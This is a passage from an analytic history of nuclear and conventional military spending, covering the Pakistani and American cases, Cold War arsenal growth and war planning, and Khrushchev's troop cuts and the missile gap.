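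Hayes described his conclusions as tentative. He found that countries with independent nuclear forces generally spent more on defence, both in total and per head. The growth rate of this spending and its share of GNP could fall, but he thought nuclear weapons reduced the share "if and only if" international conflict also declined. He thought a country with a large, steadily growing industrial economy might build a small force for prestige and freedom of action while keeping its defence costs fairly low.

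That caution is right, mainly because wars raised the starting figures for France, Britain and the United States. All three figures include the Korean War and the rearmament it prompted, and France was also fighting in Indochina until 1954 and in Algeria until 1962. Their military burden would probably have fallen after those wars even without nuclear weapons. Hayes had no comparison group of growing economies without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany or Italy, from which to estimate the size of that fall.

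The other weakness is that Hayes counted total spending, which doesn't show whether nuclear weapons replaced troops. France spent about $1.2 billion a year more in 1963–70 than in 1951–54. Nuclear spending may have risen by more than that while spending on the army fell, or both may have risen. Hayes's figures are still evidence against the hope that nuclear weapons would reduce the total budget, at least for France and China.

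### Why Pakistan kept buying conventional weapons

Ahsan Butt, a political scientist at George Mason University, looked at conventional forces directly in *Do Nuclear Weapons Affect the Guns-butter Trade-off?* (2015). He picked Pakistan as the state with the most to gain from substituting nuclear weapons for conventional forces, because it is poor, spends little on schools and hospitals, and has a much stronger rival in India. In a talk at Harvard that The Harvard Crimson covered, Butt described Pakistan as "destined to lose any conventional arms race", so it had every reason to stop competing once it had a bomb.

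Some Pakistani officials have also argued that nuclear weapons can free money for other uses. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who ran the country's nuclear weapons for 15 years, said in 2015 that the weapons had made conventional war in South Asia "near redundant". He argued that India and Pakistan could therefore invest more in their people, if their leaders were willing. Butt found that Pakistan had instead "doubled down" on the conventional posture it had before going nuclear.

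He blames this mainly on Kashmir, which Pakistan and India both claim. A state needs an army to move a border, even if a nuclear threat may protect the existing one. Pakistan's claim to Kashmir also helps its military keep its place in the country's politics and economy. Butt's *Guns and Butter in Pakistan* (2015) adds two reasons. Pakistan has been fighting the Taliban and other Islamist groups since 2004, and nuclear weapons are useless against them. It also needs enough conventional strength to resist an Indian attack at first, because an opponent may gamble that a state with only nuclear weapons won't use them, and attack.

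Butt therefore expects substitution only when a state is satisfied with its existing borders and nuclear weapons alone can deter the threats it faces. The second condition is the overlapping case in the invented example. The first matters because armies in that example exist to deter attacks, but some governments want them for other purposes.

Pakistan meets neither condition. Its case shows that poverty alone does not make a nuclear state cut its army, but it is weaker evidence on whether substituting nuclear weapons for conventional forces works for a state that wants only to be left alone. Butt's survey of Britain, China, France, India, Israel, the Soviet Union and the United States is more useful on that question. He found that these states rarely met the conditions, and never for long, and that none of the established nuclear states had a sustained slowdown in conventional spending after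 acquiring the bomb.

Under the New Look, the American army did shrink by a third between 1953 and 1956, but Butt argues that the United States could not sustain this substitution. The threat of massive retaliation, in his account, stopped being believable once the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons. The United States then moved to flexible response, the far more expensive policy of keeping conventional and nuclear options for each level of attack.

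Butt concludes that the cost of nuclear security adds to the cost of conventional security instead of replacing it. This goes a little further than his evidence, since Pakistan might have kept an even larger army without the bomb. In a 2016 study of South Asian military budgets, the Stimson Center drew attention to how fast India's defence spending had grown relative to Pakistan's. Perhaps Pakistan would have tried harder to keep up if it had no nuclear weapons, or perhaps it could not afford to. The published budgets don't show which explanation is right, and both governments reveal little about what they spend on nuclear weapons.

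A government that gains security from nuclear weapons may also expand its aims. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, a statistical study of pairs of states, found more low-level conflict in pairs where only one state had nuclear weapons. The likely reason, according to the study, is that states expand their interests after they acquire the bomb. In the model, this raises the target *S*₀, so the army may have as much to do as before.

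Conventional forces also bring political rewards at home that a nuclear arsenal does not. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) argues that the Pakistani military, after a severe crisis of legitimacy, gains more politically from celebrating conventional successes than the bomb. Battlefield achievements make the army look like the nation's active guardian. The military therefore has a reason to keep paying for jets and brigades even if they add little to deterrence.

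A search found no newer statistical tests of whether a state's own nuclear weapons reduce its conventional spending. A related study, *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI's extended military expenditure data* (Douch and Solomon, 2016), tested whether military spending in 11 countries without nuclear weapons, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, responded to the size of the world's strategic nuclear arsenals. Over 1961–2014, larger arsenals were associated with higher spending in the long run (a coefficient of 0.21). For the Cold War years alone the association was negative (−0.59), and after 1990 it disappeared. The result is unreliable because its sign changes with the period, and it concerns how other countries react to nuclear arsenals, not whether a state's nuclear weapons replace its own conventional forces.

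*Military Spending and War*, a recent economics paper, found that higher military spending reduces conflict, but that even sharp increases improve deterrence only modestly. If the same is true of cuts, a government could shrink a large army without losing much security. However, the estimate covers military spending in general, so it is not evidence that warheads are a better use of the money.

### What nuclear forces cost now

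People who think nuclear weapons are a bargain usually point to their small share of the budget. The Congressional Budget Office (2025), which estimates these costs for Congress every two years, put the American plans for 2025–2034 at $946 billion, or about $95 billion a year:

| 2025–2034 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Operating and supporting the forces | 357 |
| New missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads | 309 |
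| New command, communications and early-warning systems | 79 |
| New laboratories and production plants | 72 |
| Allowance for cost overruns | 129 |

Excluding the overruns, this is 8.4 per cent of planned defence spending over the decade. The share was 3.9 per cent in 2014, before most of the replacement programmes began, and the office expected it to peak at 9.1 per cent in 2031. Nuclear weapons account for a larger share of spending on developing and buying equipment, 11.8 per cent over the decade, so they compete more directly with new conventional weapons than one would expect from the overall share.

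The cost is also rising quickly. The budget office's ten-year estimate was 25 per cent higher than the one it had published two years earlier, and it left out a large increase in the cost of Sentinel, the new land-based missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $98 billion, up from $87 billion the year before. The budget office had expected spending to peak at $91 billion in 2031 if there were no overruns, although the two counts may not cover the same items. The largest item is the Columbia-class missile submarine. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* gives its cost as $16.1 billion in 2027, up from $9.6 billion the year before.

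Even so, the nuclear share for 2027 would be only about 6.5 per cent, because the U.S. government is asking for $1.5 trillion for defence. Some $350 billion of that is extra money that Congress would have to approve separately, and little of it is for nuclear weapons. Without it, the nuclear share would be about 8.5 per cent. Nuclear spending can rise even as its share of the defence budget falls, as it did in France in the 1960s.

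The percentage also depends on which costs analysts include. In 2015 Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, estimated that spending on nuclear forces would peak at just under 5 per cent of the defence budget. Breaking Defense reported that he included only a quarter of the bombers' operating costs and a tenth of the cost of building the new bomber, since bombers mostly have conventional missions. He left out missile-warning satellites because missile defence would need them anyway. The Congressional Budget Office includes early warning, at $78 billion over the decade. Without it, the office's figure would fall from 8.4 per cent to about 7.6, so the satellites explain only a small part of the gap with Harrison's estimate.

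Older studies that included more kinds of spending found much higher totals. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put the cost of the American nuclear programme from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, well over a quarter of all military spending in those years. Less than a tenth of the $5.5 trillion went on making the warheads. Most went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them, and the study also counted defences against nuclear attack and the handling of radioactive waste. Today's official projection excludes the clean-up of old production sites.

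The United States can also spread the fixed costs of its nuclear forces over a far larger defence budget than Britain or France can. Britain and France each spend more than a tenth of their defence budgets on nuclear forces.

Harrison had a point about how little a government could save by cutting nuclear weapons. He calculated that even radical reductions, with fewer submarines and land-based missiles and almost no air-dropped weapons, would free about $20 billion over five years. One change to health benefits for military families and retirees would have saved $26 billion. But the small nuclear share of the US defence budget is not evidence that warheads have replaced conventional forces. If they had replaced most of the army, the budget would be small and warheads would take up much of it. The US budget is huge, and more than nine-tenths of it goes on other things.

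CSIS argues instead that nuclear weapons pay for themselves by preventing wars. It starts from an estimate that Russia spent about $40 billion on the war in Ukraine between February and September 2022, equal to 14.4 per cent of its government's spending in 2021. The same percentage of the American budget would be $980 billion, close to the $1 trillion that CSIS gives for thirty years of nuclear modernisation. But there is no particular reason why an American war should cost the same share of the budget as a Russian one, and running and replacing the arsenal already costs nearly $1 trillion over ten years. More importantly, the United States also pays for conventional forces that may deter the same war, so CSIS cannot credit the whole saving to nuclear weapons.

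## Why the American arsenal kept growing

The United States had 1,169 nuclear warheads in 1953 and 22,229 in 1961, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the peak at 31,255 in 1967. The yields below are in megatons, each equal to a million tons of TNT, or about 70 Hiroshima bombs.

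| Year | Warheads | Change from previous year | Total yield, megatons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1953 | 1,169 | +328 | 73 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | +534 | 339 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | +719 | 2,880 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | +1,270 | 9,189 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | +1,851 | 17,546 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | +1,802 | 17,304 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | +4,953 | 19,055 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | +6,340 | 20,491 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | +3,591 | 10,948 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | +3,311 | 12,825 |
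| 1963 | 28,133 | +2,593 | 15,977 |
| 1964 | 29,463 | +1,330 | 16,944 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | +1,676 | 15,153 |
| 1966 | 31,175 | +36 | 14,037 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | +80 | 12,786 |

From 1962 the warhead counts are for the end of the fiscal year, so the step between 1961 and 1962 is approximate.

Threatening Soviet cities required far fewer warheads than the United States built. In 1955, with fewer than 2,500 warheads, American planners already expected an atomic campaign to destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities and kill 60 million people. The historian David Alan Rosenberg gives this estimate in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). The United States added almost nine-tenths of its 1961 arsenal after 1955.

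### Plants ordered under Truman

Truman approved three large expansions of nuclear production, in 1949, 1950 and 1952. They included five reactors in South Carolina and uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio, several of which only began working after he left office. The stockpile had already grown from 170 warheads in 1949 to 841 in 1952, or about 70 per cent a year. Between 1952 and 1961 it grew an average of 44 per cent a year, from a much larger base. Eisenhower could have run the new plants below capacity, but the government had already committed itself to the expense of building them.

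Better designs also allowed more weapons to be built from the same amount of material. Hydrogen bombs needed less uranium or plutonium than planners had expected to use per weapon, and engineers made warheads small enough for fighter-bombers, artillery and short-range rockets. Warheads accounted for only a small part of spending on nuclear forces, so once a service had bought an aircraft or a gun, another warhead for it cost little.

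Nuclear warheads were especially cheap for the services that requested them, because the Atomic Energy Commission made them and paid for them from its own budget. The Joint Chiefs sent their requirements to the commission through a liaison committee, so an Army general could ask for a thousand more atomic shells without giving up a tank battalion to pay for them.

The average yield of an American warhead rose from about 62 kilotons in 1953 to 3.2 megatons in 1957, then fell to half a megaton in 1961. The arsenal therefore grew mostly in explosive power at first and mostly in numbers later. Total yield fell by almost half in 1961 even though the number of warheads rose, because the government built 5,162 warheads and removed 1,571 larger ones, which must have averaged at least 6 megatons each.

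### Targets and the counterforce arithmetic

In the 1940s American planners aimed mainly at Soviet cities and industry. In 1949 they added targets whose destruction would slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe, and in August 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave top priority to destroying the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs. Targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons instead of its cities is called counterforce. The list of counterforce targets can keep growing as the opponent adds weapons, whereas the number of large cities hardly changes from year to year.

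An attacker can keep finding places where the enemy's weapons might be. By 1955 American planners had identified about 960 airfields as potential targets. A Strategic Air Command (SAC) study of June 1956, obtained by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, listed more than 1,100 airfields and over 1,200 cities. The Soviet air force based its Bear bombers, which could reach the United States, at only a handful of those airfields. Others held medium-range bombers that threatened Europe, or fighters that might shoot down American bombers on the way in. According to the National Security Archive (2018), intelligence found more Soviet nuclear installations, planners added them to the target lists, and the Pentagon then required more warheads.

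A simple formula shows how targets turn into warheads. Suppose the opponent has *n* targets, each weapon has a probability *p* of destroying its target, and the attacker sends *w* weapons at each. The expected number of survivors is:

*n*(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>

With 100 targets and a kill probability of 0.7:

| Weapons per target | Weapons needed | Targets expected to survive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 30 |
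| 2 | 200 | 9 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.8 |

The first hundred warheads destroy 70 targets, and the third hundred destroy about six. An attacker that assigns three warheads to each target needs three more for every launcher the opponent adds at a separate site.

The number of weapons an attacker needs can grow faster than the number of targets. A surviving launcher may destroy a city, so a government may care about the number of survivors rather than the percentage. If the opponent doubles its force from 100 launchers to 200, three weapons per launcher leave 5.4 survivors. To get back below three, the attacker needs four per launcher, or 800 weapons, up from 300 before the opponent's buildup.

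Demanding standards have a similar effect. To destroy each target with probability *a*, the attacker needs:

*w* ≥ ln(1 − *a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If each weapon has a probability *p* = 0.7 of destroying its target, a 90 per cent standard takes two weapons per target and a 97 per cent standard takes three. The opponent can also raise the number needed by strengthening its targets, which lowers *p*. Leitenberg (2026) gives the example of a missile silo strengthened from 300 to 2,000 pounds per square inch, which would probably survive a weapon that could have destroyed it before. If strengthening cut *p* from 0.7 to 0.3, the 90 per cent standard would take seven weapons instead of two.

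The formula overstates the attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that weapons fail independently and that the target is still there. Two missiles with the same design fault may both miss, and even ten missiles aimed at an empty silo would destroy no weapons. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who ran the Navy, made the second objection in 1959. He doubted that the United States could even find the Soviet missiles, because it did not yet have reconnaissance satellites.

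By 1963 the government's own studies showed little benefit from additional weapons. General Leon Johnson told President Kennedy in September that even if the United States struck first, the surviving Soviet forces could inflict an unacceptable loss. Later studies projected at least 28 million American deaths even with 1,950 Minuteman missiles, rather than the 1,100 to 1,300 then approved, and a smaller Soviet missile force than expected.

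### The first integrated war plan

In the late 1950s SAC and the regional commanders each planned their own nuclear attacks. A March 1960 analysis found that SAC had scheduled about half the strikes and the other commanders the rest, and that they were often interested in the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal 1962, or SIOP-62, combined their plans.

In 1958 Eisenhower asked for a study of the minimum force needed to deter the Soviet Union. That November, after a briefing on a war in which the United States hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, he objected to "100 per cent pulverization". But the study committee looked for the targets that would let the United States prevail in a war, which requires much more than deterring one. It recommended an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities.

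Eisenhower approved the mix in February 1960. According to Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, privately thought the overkill appalling, and Burke objected to it at the meeting. In August, despite Burke's protests, Eisenhower let the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, give the planning to SAC's commander, General Thomas Power.

Power's staff began with more than 80,000 potential targets and reduced them to 3,729 installations. Many were close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. The planners then added weapons to each aim point until they reached the assurance they wanted, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) explained to Kennedy. With 14 hours' warning, the full force would deliver 3,267 weapons, about three per aim point. The planners estimated that this attack would kill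 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China.

The damage standards explain much of the excess. The Chiefs wanted a 90 per cent chance of severely damaging Soviet nuclear forces and a 90 per cent chance of destroying half the industrial floor space in cities. They also asked for at least 75 per cent assurance that the necessary weapons would arrive. Power's staff averaged 85 per cent, according to a declassified SAC history cited in Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). Rosenberg found evidence that the staff sought up to 97 per cent for the first 200 aim points, according to the National Security Archive (2011). Under these rules, a city like Nagasaki, which one 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked in 1945, would have received three 80-kiloton weapons. The planners also underestimated what each weapon would do, because they counted mainly blast and largely ignored fire.

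Long target lists suited the Air Force. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, said of SAC's preference for overkill that "it created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". He was a Navy officer speaking almost twenty years later, so his testimony is hardly neutral, but the incentive was real. The Air Force's budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, according to the Cato Institute, although 1954 was an unusually low starting point.

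The other services had incentives too. The Navy argued for a shorter target list made up mostly of cities and government centres, which its new Polaris submarines could threaten without much help from bombers. Army and Navy planners criticised SAC in 1957 for assigning more weapons to targets than it needed, but around the same time Army leaders were considering a requirement for 151,000 nuclear weapons, most of them for battlefield use.

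Rosenberg's 1983 article *The Origins of Overkill* is the basis for most later accounts of this process. He worked from Burke's papers, which the Navy opened in the summer of 1981 and soon closed again. He relied largely on notes because the archive restricted copying. The briefing to Kennedy, declassified later, confirms the main figures for the plan.

According to Burr's summary, Rosenberg described a SAC too powerful for its rivals to restrain and a president who shared the rivals' worries but couldn't change the outcome. In his talk to the Naval Historical Center eleven years later, Rosenberg gave Eisenhower more of the responsibility. Eisenhower believed that the more terrible war looked, the better it would be deterred. He also did not want Moscow to doubt the American commitment, and he feared that any limit would help Democrats who accused him of weakness. The later version fits the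 decisions better, because Eisenhower had approved the plan's main idea after hearing the objections, even though he said the finished plan scared the devil out of him.

### Tactical weapons in Europe

SIOP-62 would have used 3,267 weapons in the opening strategic attack, at a time when the American stockpile held around 20,000. Most of the warheads were therefore for other purposes, and many were for fighting in Europe.

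By the end of 1954 the NATO allies had missed the Lisbon force goals, and the French parliament had rejected the joint European army through which West Germany was supposed to rearm. In December the allies approved MC 48, a strategy paper that based the alliance's planning on the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In MC 48 and later papers up to 1957, they planned to use tactical weapons "from the outset" of a Soviet attack, while SAC struck the Soviet Union. They also ruled out any NATO concept of limited war with the Soviet Union. The governments reserved the final decision to carry out these plans, which left NATO's commanders with the same uncertainty as the Joint Chiefs in 1953.

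Between 1952 and 1958, American planners increased the number of nuclear weapons allocated to NATO's supreme commanders from 80 to more than 3,500. In the 1960s McNamara announced that NATO's forces had 7,000 warheads, twice as many as five years before, according to a headline reproduced by the National Security Archive (2015).

The Army rebuilt its divisions around nuclear weapons. In 1956 and 1957 it replaced the infantry division's three regiments with five smaller "battle groups", which gave the new "pentomic" division its name. The groups were supposed to spread out so that one Soviet nuclear weapon could not destroy several of them. The reorganisation cut an infantry division from about 17,500 soldiers to fewer than 14,000, and atomic artillery and rockets were meant to make up for the smaller numbers. The Army found the new divisions hard to control and weak in a conventional fight,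 and gave them up in the early 1960s.

Planners who treat nuclear warheads as a replacement for shells will want them in similar quantities. The Army described a typical field army, a command of several divisions, as using 423 nuclear weapons in one day of intense combat, not counting those fired at aircraft. At that rate, one field army would have used up the entire 1957 stockpile in about two weeks. Of the 151,000 weapons that Army leaders had in mind, 104,000 were for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defence and 20,000 for allies (the parts fall slightly short of the total).

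National policy allowed for this growth. In 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson ruled that the Joint Chiefs of Staff should plan to use atomic weapons from the start of any general war, however it began. In 1959 the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* placed "main, but not sole, reliance on nuclear weapons" and called for weapons of varying sizes and yields for both limited and general war.

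### Permission in advance

A short-range weapon near the front may be lost before an order arrives from Washington. An air-defence missile must be fired even sooner, because the bombers it is meant to stop will be overhead in minutes. In 1956 Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in air defence, before the weapons were in place. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, but officials took until 1959 to turn it into detailed instructions, and he kept correcting the wording.

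According to Burr (2001), the instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad, among other emergencies. Commanders could act only if they could not reach the president in time, and only until they could. Eisenhower wanted to rule out a nuclear reply to a minor clash. In June 1958 he remarked that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Dulles worried that allied governments would hear of the arrangement and demand restrictions, or even expel American forces. In response, Eisenhower kept the document secret and let only six or seven top commanders read it.

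The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad. If the Soviet army had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, and the president had been out of reach, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it followed from the way he had arranged the defence of Europe, because smaller conventional forces left a commander less time to wait for permission. The authority apparently remained in force until at least 1964.

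### How much of the growth came from substitution

The best available breakdown is an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* runs higher than the official totals, by 23 per cent in 1953 and 8 per cent in 1961, but it separates strategic warheads from the rest:

| NRDC estimate | 1953 | 1958 | 1961 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
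| Strategic warheads | 1,000 | 5,700 | 6,874 |
| Non-strategic warheads | 436 | 4,122 | 17,237 |

On these figures, non-strategic weapons account for 74 per cent of the growth between 1953 and 1961, and for 92 per cent of it after 1958. Substitution can explain at most these shares, because many of the weapons replaced no soldiers, including warheads for shooting down bombers and the Navy's nuclear torpedoes and anti-submarine rockets.

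Between 1952 and 1958 the official American stockpile grew by 6,504 weapons, and a little over half of these, about 3,400, went to NATO commanders. Some were for bombing airfields rather than holding back Soviet divisions, so the substitution of nuclear weapons for conventional forces probably explains about half the growth in numbers up to 1961, and possibly less. It must explain a much smaller share of the growth in explosive power, because the strategic bombs were so much larger. The SIOP-62 war plan used perhaps a sixth of the warheads but more than 7,800 megatons, well over half the total yield at the end of 1961.

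The strategic arsenal would probably have grown anyway. The Joint Chiefs made Soviet nuclear forces their top-priority target in 1950, and Truman ordered both the plants and most of the bombers. If Eisenhower had kept the whole 1953 army, the United States might still have had 7,000 strategic warheads by 1961, plus several thousand for air defence and the Navy. It would also have built some battlefield weapons, since the NRDC counts 205 non-strategic warheads at the end of 1952, before the New Look.

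Substitution also explains the timing poorly. The Army made its deepest cuts between 1953 and 1956, but 88 per cent of the warheads added between 1953 and 1961 arrived after 1956. Weapons take years to design and build, so some delay is to be expected, but if warheads had only been making up for those cuts, orders should have levelled off once there were enough to do so.

After 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted stronger conventional forces and less dependence on nuclear weapons, yet the stockpile grew by another 9,000 warheads. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 requirements would have added far more, doubling the arsenal by the end of the decade. McNamara prevented this largely by having his own office, instead of the Chiefs, tell the Atomic Energy Commission how many warheads to make.

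## How the Soviet Union responded

In the early 1950s the United States could bomb the Soviet Union far more easily than the reverse. American bombers could fly from allied countries near the Soviet border, while most Soviet bombers could not reach North America and return. Even in October 1963, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could get only 90 to 115 heavy bombers over the United States if it sent all it had, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

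Soviet leaders took some time to accept what a nuclear war would do to their country. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) traces the change through Soviet archives. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war could destroy world civilisation. His rivals, led by the Communist Party chief Nikita Khrushchev, used the remark against him when they removed him in January 1955, because party doctrine held that another world war would destroy only capitalism. Khrushchev had already read a similar warning from the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of November 1955 he accepted Malenkov's view. In February 1956 he announced that the two blocs would have to coexist.

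Khrushchev gave missiles priority over bombers, but the first ones the Soviet Union built in large numbers could reach London but not New York. By September 1961 it had about 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 to 1,100 nautical miles, most of them within range of NATO countries, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Two years later, U.S. intelligence agencies expected 700 to 750 medium- and intermediate-range launchers by mid-1964, and admitted that they had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union wanted so many. One of their guesses was that it was holding Europe hostage because it could not convincingly threaten American cities.

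### Khrushchev's troop cuts

The Soviet Union began cutting its army in 1955. In January 1958 it announced a further cut of 300,000 troops, which brought the total cuts to nearly 2 million, according to *This Day In History*. No Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was on duty yet, so the early cuts cannot have depended on one.

In December 1959 Khrushchev proposed a further cut of 1 to 1.5 million troops and gave missiles as the main reason (Khrushchev, 1959, *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*). He called it "irrational" to keep such a large army alongside nuclear missiles, and asked how any group of European countries could attack the Soviet Union when it could wipe them off the face of the earth. He wanted to go ahead even if the West cut nothing, because he thought countries that kept large armies would only drain their own economies. He also suggested replacing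 part of the standing army with a militia whose members kept their civilian jobs, and flying divisions to Germany in an emergency.

Eisenhower had made much the same case in 1953, and both men worried about the economy. But Khrushchev was also short of workers because of his seven-year plan. Time's *With Epaulets Off* described the armed forces as the biggest pool of labour left in the country.

The Presidium, the party's ruling committee, backed Khrushchev on 14 December 1959. Its decision, published by the Wilson Center, called senior commanders to a conference on the 18th to work out the details. The government made the Strategic Rocket Forces a separate service at about the same time. On 14 January 1960 Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million from what he said was their current strength of 3,623,000. American intelligence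 had estimated 4,265,000, but the CIA's *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960) recommended accepting his figure and judged that the reduction made good military sense.

Khrushchev was relying on a very small intercontinental force, which Craig and Radchenko put at about a dozen missiles in early 1960. He told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that destroying the United States completely would take 300, but he thought Eisenhower would consider even one nuclear explosion in an American city too many. This standard was much less demanding than that of American counterforce planning, and cheaper to meet.

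Craig and Radchenko found no opposition in the Presidium, where the generals, many of them Khrushchev's appointees, supported the plan. But on a sleigh ride that winter, Khrushchev said he had needed "all of his authority" to persuade the military, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Both accounts may be true if the generals objected before the meeting but not at it.

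Officers had good reason to object to Khrushchev's troop cuts. Time's *The Fellow Traveler* reported that 250,000 of them were to return to civilian life, and that nearly two-thirds of those discharged in earlier cuts had become ordinary workers. The CIA's *The Impact of Khrushchev's Troop-Cut Speech on Soviet Military Doctrine* (1960) found that military writers accepted rockets as the main arm and agreed that the size of an army no longer measured a country's strength. But they also reaffirmed that a war would need all the services fighting together, which was an argument for keeping the army.

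### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The Soviet Union was not building the large fleet of long-range bombers that American officials feared in the mid-1950s, and the "bomber gap" soon disappeared from intelligence estimates. Late in 1959, U.S. intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 135 heavy bombers the following year, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

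The missile gap caused a bigger scare. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, recounts that CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. But the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational base, Plesetsk. RussianSpaceWeb counts four launch pads there and two at the Tyuratam test range.

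| ICBMs on launchers | Agencies' forecast, 1959 | Air Force forecast, 1959 | Later evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 6 at most |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 6 at most |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 120–135 (October) |
| Mid-1964 | at least 350 | 880 | 205–235 (forecast of October 1963) |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are American estimates, but by then the agencies had satellite photographs.

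In 1959 the agencies had almost no evidence about where the Soviet Union was deploying missiles, so they based their estimates partly on what they thought Soviet planners would need. They calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would give a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of a crash programme to build that many, so they predicted a smaller force, sufficient for "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability". This approach applied American counterforce reasoning to the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev thought a handful of missiles would be enough.

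The armed services' interests made the disagreement worse. In 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger American missile programme, expected about 200. Bird and Bird also blame Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's deceptions and leaks to Eisenhower's opponents. At the height of the controversy, Eisenhower suspended U-2 spy flights for sixteen months because he feared the diplomatic consequences.

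Khrushchev knew that the United States was ahead, so American talk of a missile gap alarmed him. According to Craig and Radchenko, he worried that the journalists were writing what their government thought. He could explain such falsehoods only as the work of imperialist forces, and does not seem to have considered that Americans might have believed his own claims about Soviet missiles.

The scare ended in 1961. The first successful Corona satellite had flown in August 1960, and it photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

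By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and John F. Kennedy had won the presidency while promising to close the missile gap. History News Network's *How Do Historians Evaluate the Administration of Dwight Eisenhower?* describes this as a pledge to remedy "a non-existent deficiency", which Kennedy followed with a massive increase in the arsenal. This somewhat overstates the effect of the missile gap scare, since most of the growth in American warheads came before Kennedy took office. The scare more plausibly explains why the United States bought so many long-range missiles so quickly.

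### Berlin and Cuba

Khrushchev also used his supposed missile strength to demand changes abroad. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. He put the chance of a general war over the city at about 5 per cent. When the West refused, he let the deadline pass because he was unwilling to run even that risk. The threat of nuclear war might deter an invasion of the Soviet Union, but it did not force Western troops out of a city they already occupied.

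Khrushchev made the troop cuts during a period of better relations with the United States, which began when he visited Eisenhower in September 1959. In February 1960 he even suggested to the Presidium that the Soviet Union offer to destroy all its missiles if others did the same. On 1 May a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Eisenhower refused to apologise, their summit in Paris collapsed, and Khrushchev threatened to increase missile production.

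Khrushchev renewed the Berlin ultimatum in June 1961. According to Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*, he suspended the Soviet troop cuts on 8 July, saying that a Western military build-up over Berlin had "compelled" him to. In August East Germany closed the border and began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its workers from leaving but left the Western troops in place. In October the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. Craig and Radchenko see the test as an attempt to recover lost prestige.

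A year later Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Some historians explain this by Soviet nuclear inferiority, and the launcher numbers support them. In September 1961 the United States estimated that the Soviet Union had at least ten times as many medium-range launchers as intercontinental ones. The medium-range missiles could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. Moving some to Cuba was a quick way to threaten American cities with more missiles while the Soviet Union waited for better ICBMs.

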